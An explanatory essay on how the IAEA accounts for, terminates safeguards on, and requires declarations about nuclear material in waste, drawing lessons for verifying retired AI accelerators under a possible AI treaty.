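# Nuclear waste declarations and end-of-life accounting for retired AI accelerators

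## Why removals matter in an inventory of nuclear material or AI chips

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses nuclear safeguards, a system of accounting, reporting and inspection, to check that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Its inspectors compare what a state reports with what they find in reactors, fuel plants and stores. Some of the material ends up in waste, and the IAEA can agree to stop accounting for it once it is no longer practicable to recover. The plutonium in that waste still exists, but inspectors no longer routinely check it.

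Any agreement that counted AI accelerators, the processors used to train and run large AI models, would face a similar problem. Owners eventually retire these chips, then store them, resell them, strip them for parts or destroy them. Whoever keeps the account would need a rule for when to remove a chip from it, and a way to check whether chips reported as scrapped really were. No agreement in force requires states to declare their chips. The nuclear rules are useful mainly because states and inspectors have worked with them for half a century and have made mistakes with them.

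### The IAEA and its two agreements

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards through a comprehensive safeguards agreement. These agreements follow a 1971 model text known as INFCIRC/153. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), such an agreement covers all source and special fissionable material (in practice uranium, thorium and plutonium) in all of a state's peaceful nuclear activities. Under the agreement, diversion means removing material from peaceful activities for nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown", so an inspector who finds plutonium missing does not have to show that it went into a bomb.

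Until the 1990s, inspectors spent most of their effort on material that states had declared. In 1991, it emerged that safeguards had missed Iraq's nuclear weapon programme. *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* recounts that this discovery dismayed the people working against the spread of nuclear weapons. Some of the secret work took place at sites the IAEA was inspecting, in buildings next to the ones inspectors entered. According to the *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, the IAEA could have inspected better, but the main limits lay in the safeguards system itself. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, adds that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite the inspections, and that this near miss drove governments to strengthen them.

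The IAEA responded in 1993 with a programme to test a state's declaration for completeness as well as correctness. A declaration is correct if every entry matches what is actually there, and complete if nothing is missing. Completeness is much harder to establish, because an inspector has no reason to visit a building that nobody has mentioned. Part of the programme needed legal powers that the IAEA lacked. States grant these powers by accepting the Additional Protocol, whose model text the IAEA's Board of Governors approved in May 1997. A state that accepts it declares more of its nuclear activities and lets inspectors into more places. It must also tell the IAEA about the location or further processing of certain waste on which safeguards have ended.

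The IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025. Of these, 144 also had an Additional Protocol, and 138 of those 144 had a comprehensive agreement. In a 2026 statement to the Board of Governors, the EU described a comprehensive agreement combined with an Additional Protocol as the current verification standard. In 2025, the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

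Baker found no known major failure under the two agreements combined, whereas the older system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. This is encouraging, but the record would not include violations that nobody detected.

### The material balance

For declared material, inspectors rely on a calculation called the material balance. The operator of a plant keeps a running record of what comes in and what goes out, and from time to time (often once a year) counts and measures everything on hand. The gap between the record and the count is the *material unaccounted for*, usually shortened to MUF:

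MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

The part in parentheses is the book inventory, the amount that ought to be there.

A hypothetical plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium and receives 20 kg. It ships 28 kg to another plant and discards 2 kg in waste, so removals total 30 kg and the book inventory is 90 kg. If the staff find 90 kg at the end of the year, the MUF is zero. If someone has secretly taken 8 kg, the staff find 82 kg and the MUF is 8 kg.

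The 8 kg figure is the IAEA's *significant quantity* for plutonium, roughly the amount from which the IAEA cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive device. For highly enriched uranium, the significant quantity is 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. Both amounts allow for processing losses in making a weapon, so they differ from the critical mass, the minimum needed to sustain a chain reaction.

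A thief who has taken 8 kg and has access to the records has two obvious ways to bring the material unaccounted for (MUF) back to zero. The thief can report a closing stock of 90 kg when only 82 kg is there, or report the stock correctly and record 10 kg of discarded waste instead of 2 kg.

| Plutonium, kg | Nothing taken | 8 kg taken, nothing hidden | 8 kg taken, false stock count | 8 kg taken, false removal |
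|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Additions | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Removals entered | 30 | 30 | 30 | 38 |
| Book inventory | 90 | 90 | 90 | 82 |
| Closing stock reported | 90 | 82 | 90 | 82 |
| MUF | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Plutonium really on site | 90 | 82 | 82 | 82 |

Both false accounts balance, but a false stock count is easier to detect because the containers are still in the store. An inspector who measures enough of them will find some that hold less than their labels state. After a false removal, every container in the store holds exactly what the operator reports. The only wrong number is the one for the waste that has left, which may by now be underground or mixed into something else. An inspector who did not measure the waste before it left has very little to measure afterwards.

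An inflated shipment is easier to catch than an inflated discard. The IAEA matches the sender's entries for a shipment against the receiver's, so 36 kg sent and 28 kg received would raise questions unless the receiver was complicit. A discard has no matching receiver's entry. The IAEA lists overstated discards among the known ways of concealing a diversion, and its statisticians call such entries "MUF tuners", meaning changes to the account that a diverter can use, if no one verifies them, to set the material unaccounted for (MUF) to any convenient value. A diverter can also spread the overstatement over time, and 8 kg over a year of waste shipments is about two-thirds of a kilogram a month.

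Plants that handle nuclear material as powders or liquids do not report a MUF of exactly zero. Scales and detectors have errors and some material sticks to pipes, so a small positive or negative MUF is normal. Evaluators check whether the MUF is larger than measurement error can explain, commonly by testing whether it exceeds two or three standard deviations. The uncertainty is by far the largest for waste. The IAEA's expected uncertainty for closing the balance, as one standard deviation, is 0.2% for a uranium enrichment plant, 1% for a plutonium reprocessing plant, 4% for a separate scrap store, and 25% for a separate waste store.

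Those percentages greatly affect how much plutonium could go missing unnoticed. At 1%, the standard deviation reaches 8 kg, or one significant quantity, only when the account covers 800 kg of plutonium, but at 25% it does so with just 32 kg. A loss of one significant quantity from that waste store would be well within the measurement error, and a test set at two standard deviations would raise an alarm only if 16 kg were missing, half of the plutonium there. The percentages come from operating experience in the 1970s, and modern instruments may do better on some kinds of waste. But waste is still physically hard to measure, because it can contain almost anything and the material around the plutonium disturbs the reading. Hydrogen, for example, affects neutron counts.

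### The case for counting chips

An AI accelerator is a processor tailored to the arithmetic of large AI models. Examples include the graphics processing units (GPUs) in AI data centres and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). General-purpose processors can do the same calculations, but much less efficiently, so developers of the largest models depend on accelerators.

Researchers who study possible treaties on AI have settled on these chips largely because the other inputs to AI are harder to control or verify. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes three main inputs to an AI system: data, algorithms and computing hardware. A state can copy data and cannot convincingly prove that it kept no copy. Controlling algorithms would mean controlling the people who know them. Hardware is physical, so an inspector can go and look at it. States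 already declare how much nuclear material they hold and where, and inspectors check those declarations. Baker argues that, with enough preparation, the same could work for the large collections of specialised chips on which companies train AI models.

If the total number of chips is known, every chip in a declared and acceptable use is one that cannot be used for something else. Harack and colleagues point out that as declared activities account for more of the total, the possible scale of undeclared ones shrinks. Inspectors therefore only have to account for enough of the known chips that the remainder is too small to worry about, without searching a whole country for hidden data centres.

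Owners could hide chips by falsely recording them as destroyed. Suppose manufacturers have made 1,000,000 chips of some type, and owners declare 950,000 in use and 40,000 destroyed. If those declarations are accurate, at most 10,000 chips are in undeclared use. If half of the destruction records are false, the number could be as high as 30,000, and inspectors could visit every declared data centre without finding a discrepancy.

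Harack and colleagues concede that the total itself may be wrong, since a state could make chips in secret. They expect large-scale secret production to be hard alongside open production, because both need the same money and skilled people. This reasoning gives an estimate of the uncertainty but not a firm upper limit.

The objection about location is harder to answer. Armed forces that regard chips as part of their military strength will not want a rival to know where all their chips are. Baker answers that states have accepted worse, since nearly all of them disclosed the sites of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. That precedent is probably weaker than it sounds, because each side already had satellites to track the other's weapons, so the declarations may have revealed little that was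 new. A room full of chips in an ordinary building is much harder to spot from above, and declaring its address would reveal more. Harack and colleagues suggest strictly monitoring the hardware while keeping its exact position hidden, but the equipment for this would first have to be developed and installed.

All of this is still a proposal. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after about five years of serious effort. Those rules would cover much more than a count of chips, so a count alone might be possible sooner. Baker points out that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones, and recommends that AI verification also start with a limited system that states can extend. Baker also concedes that states are probably less willing to accept the burdens of inspection for AI than they were for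 nuclear weapons, at least until the dangers of AI seem more pressing.

### Bulk waste and separate items

The IAEA already keeps two kinds of account. Plants that process powders and solutions handle nuclear material in bulk, so their accounts have to allow for measurement error. At most reactors and fuel stores, the material stays inside sealed fuel assemblies, and inspectors count and identify the assemblies and check that they are intact. In these item accounts, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero. Any other result indicates a problem, perhaps only a bookkeeping mistake, that someone has to investigate.

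An AI chip is more like a fuel assembly than a drum of waste, because it is a separate object that can carry a unique identifier and be counted without measurement error. An inspector could pick a number from the list and ask to see that chip. Fraud would still be possible through substitution. The IAEA warns of dummy fuel assemblies in place of real ones, and a dead chip with another chip's label would serve the same purpose. But an owner who diverted chips could not hide the loss in measurement error, as the operator of a plutonium plant might. This makes a false removal entry relatively more attractive, so the accounting for retired chips matters more than its nuclear counterpart.

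Chips are also harder to track than plutonium once they leave an inventory. Plutonium gives off radiation that instruments can detect, and it has no lawful second-hand market. A chip that is switched off has no distinctive emissions, and one person can carry it out of a building. It can also be sold to a legitimate buyer, who can use it for the same work.

Most plutonium in waste stays usable in a weapon for thousands of years, while a chip loses value as newer models do more work for the same electricity. An ageing chip becomes less worth hiding each year, which helps inspectors, but its owner also becomes more likely to remove it from the inventory for ordinary commercial reasons, which complicates the accounting. A data-centre operator that wrote off a fifth of its chips in one year would probably just be upgrading, whereas a write-off of that size at a plutonium store would prompt an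 inspection.

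## How nuclear material in waste is taken off the books

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the IAEA decides whether nuclear material in waste can be taken off the account. For most waste, the decision depends on whether the material is "practicably irrecoverable". A plant operator cannot remove plutonium from the account just by calling it waste, because operators usually class material as waste once their own process can no longer use it, and another plant might still be able to recover it.

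### The legal test

Under paragraph 11 of INFCIRC/153, safeguards on nuclear material end if the IAEA determines that a process has consumed the material, that the material is now too dilute for any nuclear use relevant to safeguards, or that it "has become practicably irrecoverable". *A Proposal for Technical Criteria for Termination of Safeguards*, by Fattah and Khlebnikov, quotes the paragraph in full.

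Consumption is rarely disputed, because uranium that has split in a reactor no longer exists. The other two grounds are matters of degree. Linsley and Fattah, in *The interface between nuclear safeguards and radioactive waste disposal* (1994), report the argument that nuclear material can be recovered from any physical form if cost doesn't matter. Someone therefore has to decide how costly and difficult recovery must be before the material can be taken off the books, and paragraph 11 gives no figure.

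The IAEA currently defines material as practicably irrecoverable when making similar material from scratch would be cheaper than recovering it, according to *International Safeguards in the Design of Radioactive Waste Management Programmes* (2025), its guide for people who design and run waste plants. The IAEA adds in the same guide that recovery should be so slow and expensive that a state could hardly manage it unnoticed and would probably choose another route.

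*Report of Foreign Travel* (Moran, 1988) reproduces a 1988 IAEA working paper that called economics a questionable criterion, because a government that wants a secret stockpile might prefer costly recovery from waste that nobody watches to cheap diversion from a store full of cameras. The working paper also described the opposite risk, that inspectors who assume a diverter has technology nobody is known to possess will waste effort guarding material that cannot be recovered.

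If waste meets none of the grounds for terminating safeguards, but the state considers recovering the nuclear material impractical or undesirable for now, the state and the IAEA consult under paragraph 35 on which safeguards to apply. The IAEA's Legal Division has ruled that this paragraph does not allow termination. The IAEA may agree to lighter measures, but the material stays under safeguards.

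### Measured discards and retained waste

Each of these two outcomes has its own entry in the accounts. A *measured discard* is material that the operator has measured, or estimated from measurements, and disposed of so that it is unsuitable for further nuclear use. *Retained waste* is material that the operator considers unrecoverable for the time being and keeps in storage. Both entries reduce the book inventory in the same way, but safeguards end on a measured discard and continue on retained waste.

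To make a measured discard, the state sends the IAEA an inventory change report with the amount. In the 1980s the facility attachment, a plant-specific annex to the safeguards agreement, usually set a monthly limit of 0.01 to 0.1 effective kilograms. For plutonium, an effective kilogram is a kilogram. Safeguards on discards below the limit normally ended when the IAEA received the report. The operator and the state had to consult the IAEA before making discards above the limit, but they did not always do so.

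Moran's report includes an IAEA survey of every measured discard from 1984 to 1987. Operators in roughly 90 to 100 accounting areas reported discards each year. Across all facilities under safeguards, these discards totaled about 0.5 to 1.25 significant quantities a year. Because the amounts were small, inspectors did not normally verify them, and they never verified the disposal.

The totals suggest that little could be recovered from the waste. They are weaker evidence against false entries, because they are the operators' own figures. A plutonium plant with the highest monthly limit could write off 1.2 kg a year without asking anyone, so a diverter who hid thefts this way would need almost seven years to reach 8 kg. The limits were also too low for future large reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent fuel to recover its plutonium and uranium. The IAEA's staff expected these plants to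 discard more than ten times as much.

An operator can also divert plutonium by understating how much is in the waste. The IAEA describes an operator who deliberately makes extraction less efficient, so that more plutonium goes into the waste, and then records too low a figure for it. The operator can recover the surplus later, when inspectors no longer verify the waste. The shortfall in the plant's product would still have to fit within the plant's measurement error, but at a large plant that error may be big enough to hide a useful amount.

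An operator has to return retained waste to the account at exactly the figure originally entered before processing or repacking it, moving it to another accounting area or asking for termination. Suppose a plant moved 2.0 kg of plutonium to retained waste and the operator now measures 1.7 kg. The operator first adds 2.0 kg back and then records a change of −0.3 kg. If the operator added only 1.7 kg, the missing 0.3 kg would never appear in the accounts as a discrepancy.

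In 1988, retained waste did not appear on the inventory lists that inspectors checked, and IAEA staff suspected that operators had thrown away an unknown but possibly large share of it. Some had gone into shallow burial sites. Operators had occasionally dug up such sites to look for apparently missing material, and had recovered useful quantities. Experts who met that year proposed reviewing the retained waste category and possibly abolishing it. The category survived, and states now also use it for treated waste that they are holding until they have enough for a single termination request.

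### From quantity to concentration

Until the late 1980s the IAEA limited measured discards by total quantity alone. In September 1988 it brought 43 participants from 17 countries and two international organisations to Vienna to discuss, among other things, what should count as practicably irrecoverable. France and West Germany wanted safeguards to end as early as possible, under criteria set for each plant. France argued that sufficiently diluted waste should leave the account regardless of its total quantity. The United States thought it was too early to set any criteria.

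A participant from Euratom, the European Community's nuclear authority, made the most concrete proposal, speaking in a personal capacity. Waste would count as irrecoverable if extracting pure plutonium from it cost considerably more, say ten times more, than extracting it from spent fuel. For uranium-235, the comparison would be with the cost of mining it. The participant argued that only cost can combine obstacles as different as dilution, radioactivity and depth of burial in one measure. Costs vary between countries, but it is still useful to rate the difficulty of recovery by what it would cost a standard, highly skilled operator.

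The group advised the IAEA to write criteria covering the type of waste, its concentration, its chemical and physical form, and the presence of fission products, the intensely radioactive atoms left when uranium or plutonium splits. The group did not adopt a number. It ruled out terminating safeguards on spent fuel, even in a sealed underground repository. For other waste, it recommended that the IAEA verify the material before terminating safeguards but not afterwards. Once waste had met the criteria and left the plant's account, the group said, the IAEA should not try to ensure that the state disposed of it in any particular way.

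Further meetings in 1989 and 1990 produced technical criteria, but according to Linsley and Fattah the participants still disagreed about the quantity limits. The IAEA adopted a policy in mid-1994, which is summarised in an IAEA conference paper, *Termination of international safeguards on nuclear material discards*. The policy focuses on conditioned waste from reprocessing, meaning waste fixed in glass, cement or another solid. The IAEA must approve how the operator handles the waste until safeguards end, and determine that the waste type, conditioning and concentration meet specific criteria. The agency also asks the state storing the waste to report later movement or processing.

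The IAEA put the concentration limits in internal guidance. According to *Algorithm for Establishing Safeguards Termination Concentration Limits* (Hogue, Moran and colleagues, 2018), the IAEA relied on expert recommendations for unconditioned waste, while for conditioned waste the experts used a US algorithm that used cost as a measure of the effort needed to recover the material.

In 2016 the IAEA convened experts again to revise the criteria. They recommended that recovering plutonium or enriched uranium from waste should take ten times as much effort as producing similar material from ore. For natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium, equal effort would be enough. The experts also wanted the limits to reflect whether recovery would require a hot cell (a heavily shielded room with remote-controlled tools), a sealed glove box, or less protection. They favoured giving credit for waste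 that an operator had already leached with strong acid, because the leaching had failed to extract whatever material remained.

### What the IAEA asks for now

The 2025 guide has no legal status of its own, but in it the IAEA sets out current practice. For conditioned waste, termination generally depends on four conditions:

- (a) The state has told the IAEA where the waste is at the time of termination.
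- (b) The state has agreed to report any later transfer to another location without delay.
- (c) The state has agreed to inform the IAEA in advance of any chemical or physical processing to recover material from the waste.
- (d) The state has agreed to put the nuclear material back under safeguards before such processing starts.

These commitments usually appear in the facility attachment and are separate from the duty to declare certain waste under the Additional Protocol. They mean that a state with only a comprehensive agreement still has to report after termination, contrary to what Hogue and colleagues wrote in 2018. But all four conditions depend on the state informing the IAEA. Inspectors no longer verify the quantity of material in the waste, so they would have to learn of a broken commitment in some other way.

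For unconditioned waste the IAEA typically restricts the total amount. The cap may be a percentage of the plant's inventory or throughput, a percentage of a significant quantity for each type of material across the whole state, or both. Unconditioned waste also gets the lowest concentration limits, because no solid matrix stands between a diverter and the material. The IAEA sorts waste into six forms:

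| Waste form | Where the nuclear material is | What recovery would involve |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditioned | Loose, or stuck to surfaces | Often only leaching |
| Overpacked or compacted | In a drum or box, sometimes crushed | Opening the package; moderate extra effort |
| Macroencapsulated | In pieces from millimetres to tens of centimetres across, set in cement, bitumen or polymer | Breaking up the block, then perhaps sieving |
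| Microencapsulated | In grains of about a thousandth of a millimetre, spread through cement, polymer or metal | Grinding the block and dissolving all of it |
| Vitrified | Bound into glass at or near the atomic level | Very aggressive chemicals, such as hot hydrofluoric acid |
| Ceramic | Inside the crystal structure itself | Usually complete dissolution |

Waste that would need a hot cell gets an even higher limit. The exact limits are usually negotiable case by case, so the IAEA advises states to consult it before they treat any waste. If a state mixes its waste into the wrong kind of concrete, the material may remain under safeguards even though the state has paid for conditioning.

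Terminating safeguards on waste also has drawbacks. Diluting the material in concrete increases the volume of waste, which takes up space in a disposal site, and some countries legally require operators to minimise that volume. A state that already plans a safeguarded repository for high-level waste, the most radioactive kind, may find it cheaper to keep its other waste concentrated and bury it there under safeguards.

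### Two cases from the IAEA's guide

The IAEA illustrates the procedure with nine fictional cases, each assembled from the experience of several states. One follows liquid waste from a reprocessing plant. The liquid is full of fission products, but only about 0.01% of its mass is nuclear material. The plant stores the liquid in tanks, which are sealed after verification, and records it as retained waste.

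When the plant is ready to make glass, the operator returns a batch of tanks to the account and sends the liquid through a measuring tank. A laboratory analyzes a sample to find the ratios of curium to uranium and to plutonium. The operator then melts the liquid with glass-forming powder, pours the mixture into a canister and welds it shut. An unattended instrument reads the canister's label and counts the neutrons from curium-244. The count shows how much curium is inside, and the two ratios convert that into amounts of uranium and plutonium.

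Once a month the state asks the IAEA to terminate safeguards on the finished canisters. The request lists the properties of the glass, the concentration of nuclear material and the total amount. After the IAEA approves, staff remove the seals and move the canisters to a storage vault. The state continues to track where they are.

This plant is a favourable example because its designers planned the measurements with the IAEA. The operator measures the waste while it is still a well-mixed liquid, and the neutron count provides a check on the finished canister.

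In another case, surveyors found more than 40,000 tonnes of contaminated soil at a former uranium enrichment plant. The soil contained an estimated 4,000 kg of uranium, enriched to at most 4% uranium-235. The IAEA had already classed the plant as decommissioned, so no plant account remained. The state had to add the uranium to a national account as an "accidental gain" before it could ask to remove it.

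A conveyor belt with radiation detectors sorted the soil. The more active part went into containers for disposal as low-level waste. The rest, about 70% of the mass, was low enough in radioactivity for an ordinary landfill, and the state requested termination of safeguards on it as unconditioned waste. This soil contained up to 2,800 kg of uranium, including about 112 kg of uranium-235. For low-enriched uranium (below 20% uranium-235), a significant quantity is 75 kg of uranium-235, so the landfill soil held up to about one and a half significant quantities. The IAEA therefore capped the total amount and restricted the flow.

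The operator had proposed blending all the soil until it was dilute enough for landfill. The state authority refused on environmental grounds because it considered the dilution unnecessary. The 1988 group had predicted such conflicts when it found no direct relation between safeguards criteria and public health rules. The IAEA can therefore accept a treatment that is illegal, or keep safeguards on waste that is safe to bury.

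### A formula for recovery effort

Both cases depend on a concentration limit, and Hogue and colleagues propose a way to calculate one. Their algorithm is a suggestion to the IAEA, not an IAEA rule. It uses uranium ore with 1,000 grams of uranium per tonne as its yardstick and compares the work of extracting material from waste with the work of extracting uranium from that ore:

T = c × W × Σ (k × E × H × V)

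T is the highest concentration, in grams per tonne, at which safeguards could end. W is the significant quantity in kilograms, which is 8 for plutonium and 10,000 for natural uranium. For enriched uranium, W is the total weight of uranium that contains one significant quantity of uranium-235, so W is 75 ÷ 0.05 = 1,500 for uranium enriched to 5%. The constant c converts effort into concentration.

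The sum runs over five processing steps, from opening the container to producing a purified oxide. For each step, k is the step's share of the total work of processing ore. E is the effort the step takes for a given waste, on a scale where ore scores 100. V is the volume to process relative to ore. H adjusts for radiation. It is 1 for ordinary work, 5 at a dose rate of 1 gray per hour one metre from the waste, and 20 at 10 grays per hour or more. Hogue and colleagues chose those thresholds because four hours of exposure would probably make a worker vomit at the lower dose rate and completely incapacitate them at the higher one.

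| Step | k | Ore, E | Cement, E | Ceramic, E | Combustible waste, E × V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opening and pretreatment | 0.05 | 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 2. Crushing and milling | 0.35 | 100 | 100 | 250 | 2 |
| 3. Leaching or dissolving | 0.25 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| 4. Chemical extraction | 0.15 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| 5. Conversion to oxide | 0.20 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Weighted sum with H = 1 | 1.00 | 100 | 105 | 157.5 | 34.7 |

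The constant c is calculated from ore, which has a limit of 1,000 g/t by definition, a W of 10,000 and a sum of 100, so c = 1,000 ÷ (10,000 × 100) = 0.001. Natural uranium in cement then has a limit of 0.001 × 10,000 × 105 = 1,050 g/t, slightly above ore because the container is harder to open. Combustible waste has a much lower limit, about 350 g/t, because a diverter would have less work to do. Burning it leaves about a tenth of the volume, and the ash is easy to mill.

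For high-level waste in ceramic, the calculation includes the radiation factor of 20. Hogue and colleagues give a limit of 22 g/t for plutonium but do not show which steps they multiplied by this factor. Applying it only to steps 1 to 4 reproduces their figure. This would make sense, because the diverter has separated the plutonium from the fission products by step 5. The first four steps add up to 137.5, which becomes 2,750 after multiplication by 20. Step 5 adds another 20, for a total of 2,770, and the limit is 0.001 × 8 × 2,770 = 22.2 g/t. Applying the factor to all five steps would give a limit of 25.2 g/t.

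| Waste form | Natural uranium, g/t | Uranium at 5%, g/t | Uranium at 90%, g/t | Plutonium, g/t | Waste holding one significant quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium ore (yardstick) | 1,000 | – | – | – | 10,000 t |
| Cement | 1,050 | 160 | 3 | – | 9,500 t |
| High-level waste in ceramic | – | 4,160 | 80 | 22 | 360 t |
| Unconditioned combustible waste | 350 | 50 | 1 | – | 29,000 t |

The last column depends only on the waste form. At the limit, a diverter who wanted one significant quantity would have to process 360 tonnes of the ceramic, whether it held plutonium or uranium. Each tonne of ceramic takes about 28 times as much work as a tonne of ore, so this would take as much work as processing about 10,000 tonnes of ore.

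### How far to trust the formula

Equal effort is a weak standard for plutonium. A diverter who processes 10,000 tonnes of ore gets 10 tonnes of natural uranium, which cannot be used in a bomb without enrichment or irradiation in a reactor. The same effort spent on the ceramic yields 8 kg of plutonium, which needs neither, so waste at the calculated limit would be the more attractive source.

The 2016 experts asked for a tenfold margin, and they compared waste with the production of similar material, which for plutonium includes running a reactor and reprocessing its fuel. Hogue and colleagues acknowledge that their limit does not include the factor of ten. Dividing it by ten would give about 2.2 g/t for plutonium in ceramic and raise the tonnage to 3,600, but would still leave out the work of making the plutonium in the first place.

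The limit for ceramic is high mainly because of radiation. With H set to 1 throughout, the limit for plutonium would be only 1.3 g/t. The factor of 20 comes from comparing the operating costs of uranium purification and conversion with those of reprocessing, and a factor of 10 would roughly halve the limit. The radiation also fades long before the plutonium decays, because caesium-137 and strontium-90, two of the main fission products in old waste, have half-lives of about 30 years, compared with about 24,000 years for plutonium-239. Once the dose rate fell into the middle band, the formula would give a limit of 5.7 g/t, and waste released at 22 g/t would be at nearly four times that limit. The formula has no term for time, although the IAEA's definition of practicably irrecoverable refers to "a certain point in time".

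Hogue and colleagues state that the effort scores are expert judgement. Specialists at four American institutions estimated the effort needed to recover the material by the easiest route with commercially available equipment, excluding the effort of acquiring and installing it. At least one score looks inconsistent. The experts reportedly saw no significant difference in the effort of crushing and milling the various non-metal solids, yet the score for that step is 250 for ceramic and 100 for cement. If the ceramic score were also 100, the plutonium limit for ceramic would fall from 22 to about 14 g/t. Hogue and colleagues intended specialists in each waste form to review the values, and the IAEA could substitute its own.

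A concentration limit also does not limit total quantity. The landfill soil in the IAEA's case contained about 100 grams of uranium per tonne. If soil is as hard to process as ore, the formula allows about 190 g/t for uranium at 4%, so this soil would pass, and so would ten times as much of it. Only the separate cap on unconditioned waste would prevent a state from releasing many significant quantities. The IAEA started with quantity limits and added concentration limits later, and it evidently still needs both for loose waste.

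Euratom chose a simpler method. In 1994 Linsley and Fattah described Euratom as not allowing termination at all, but by 2016 it had its own concentration limits. It too started from ore at 1,000 g/t and adjusted for significant quantities, but it ignored the form of the waste. Scaling this way would give plutonium a limit of 1,000 × 8 ÷ 10,000 = 0.8 g/t, whether the waste is glass or loose rubbish. This rule is easier to check because inspectors need to know only what the waste contains, not how hard it would be to take apart. It is also much stricter on high-level waste, and operators don't get a higher limit for turning a liquid into glass.

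## What must still be declared about the waste

After safeguards on waste end, a state with an Additional Protocol must still report some of that waste to the IAEA under Article 2.a.(viii). The state must declare where the waste goes and whether anyone plans to process it further, but it need not declare how much nuclear material the waste contains.

### Which waste the article covers

The IAEA's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* (2005) is the version for EU states without nuclear weapons. Its Article 2.a.(viii) matches the model text except for a cross-reference. The article applies to intermediate or high-level waste containing plutonium, high enriched uranium or uranium-233, if safeguards on the waste have ended under paragraph 11 of the comprehensive agreement.

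High-level waste is radioactive enough to give off substantial heat, and intermediate-level waste often needs shielding or remote handling. The article does not cover low-level waste, such as lightly contaminated clothing, even if it contains plutonium.

The three named materials can all be used in a nuclear explosive without further enrichment or irradiation. High enriched uranium contains at least 20% uranium-235, and reactors make uranium-233 from thorium. Under this article, a state does not have to declare waste that contains only thorium or low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium. The state in the IAEA's fictional landfill case therefore would not have to report where the soil went.

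The article sets no minimum amount, so it covers even a drum of intermediate-level waste containing one gram of plutonium. By contrast, the protocol's rule on uranium not yet pure enough for fuel generally applies only to holdings above ten tonnes.

Spent fuel and retained waste are still under safeguards, so they stay in the ordinary accounts. The state must separately declare quantities of material that the IAEA has exempted from safeguards, for example because the amount is small. Article 2.a.(viii) does not mention quantities.

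Neptunium and americium, which also form in reactors, are left out too, although weapons could be made from them. Reactors make only about 2 grams of neptunium for every 100 grams of plutonium. The IAEA judged in its *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) that too little separated neptunium existed to justify detailed accounting. States can report both elements voluntarily.

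The guidelines link the article to the growing stock of vitrified waste on which safeguards had ended. *Geological Disposal* (2015), Radioactive Waste Management's guide for British waste producers, explains that safeguards can end on waste in a long-term store, even if it is not underground. An operator could take that waste out again. According to the IAEA, newer chemical methods make it possible, though not simple, to extract plutonium from liquid high-level waste. Some states have considered separating long-lived elements to make their waste less hazardous, and some of those elements could have commercial uses. A plant built for either purpose could also recover plutonium.

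### What counts as further processing

Under the protocol, "further processing" excludes repackaging the waste or conditioning it for storage or disposal without separating its elements. An operator can put a corroded drum inside a larger one, or set loose waste in cement, without giving the IAEA advance notice. Dissolving glass to extract its plutonium requires notice, and so does extracting caesium for sale, even if all the plutonium stays in the residue.

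The exclusion may also let an operator prepare for recovery without giving notice. An operator could break up and grind cement blocks, claiming to repack the waste in better containers. This separates no elements, so the state could argue that it owes no notice. Hogue and colleagues propose effort scores in which opening and crushing account for 45 of the 105 points for cement. More than two-fifths of the recovery work could therefore be finished before the duty to notify clearly applied. The state would still need a believable reason for the grinding if an inspector saw it.

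Other parts of the protocol may give the IAEA an earlier warning. States must declare fuel-cycle research that they fund, authorise or control, including research that uses no nuclear material. They must also make "every reasonable effort" to report private research on processing this kind of waste. A laboratory that tested a new separation method on non-radioactive substitutes should therefore appear in a declaration, possibly years before anyone opened a canister. States must also declare their approved plans for developing the fuel cycle over the next ten years.

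### The deadlines

Under Article 3.e of the protocol, the state must notify the IAEA 180 days before further processing and, by 15 May each year, report any changes of location during the previous calendar year.

Six months gives the IAEA time to ask questions and visit. It also gives the state time to put the material back under safeguards. The state will normally have agreed to do this when safeguards on the conditioned waste ended.

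A state may declare a change of location long after the move, because it reports these changes yearly. If an operator moved canisters on 1 January 2026, the state could wait until 15 May 2027 to report it, 499 days later. Even a move on 31 December could go unreported for 135 days. But for conditioned waste, the state has normally also agreed to report transfers without delay, as a condition of termination. The yearly declaration does not replace that commitment, because the IAEA states in its guidelines that Article 2 is not meant to limit its right to information under other provisions. A state that moves a glass canister must therefore notify the IAEA promptly and then include the move in its next yearly declaration. For waste removed from the accounts before the IAEA's 1994 policy, the state may have made no such commitment, in which case the IAEA would have to wait for the yearly declaration.

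Article 3.a of the protocol does not require an initial list of this waste, although states must submit most of their other declarations within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force. A canister that never moves may therefore never appear in a declaration under Article 2.a.(viii). The IAEA's guidelines explain that Article 3.a is based on the presumption that the agency already knows where the waste is, and that the agency will contact the state separately if it does not. That presumption looks optimistic for older waste, because inspectors in the 1980s never verified the disposal of measured discards.

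### A sample declaration

The guidelines include an optional standard form, which nearly all states that submitted declarations before 2004 used. Part (a) is for changes of location and Part (b) is for notice of further processing.

The IAEA illustrates the form with an imaginary country, Ruritania. In Part (a), Ruritania reports moving hulls, the pieces of metal tubing left after a reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel inside. The table compares the IAEA's form with Euratom's new form for the same purpose.

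| Information | Ruritania's entry | IAEA form | New Euratom form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste type before conditioning | Hulls | Requested | Required |
| Conditioned form | Cement blocks | Optional | Required |
| Number of items | 15 | Optional | Required |
| Plutonium | 35 g | Optional | Required |
| High enriched uranium | 40 g | Optional | Required |
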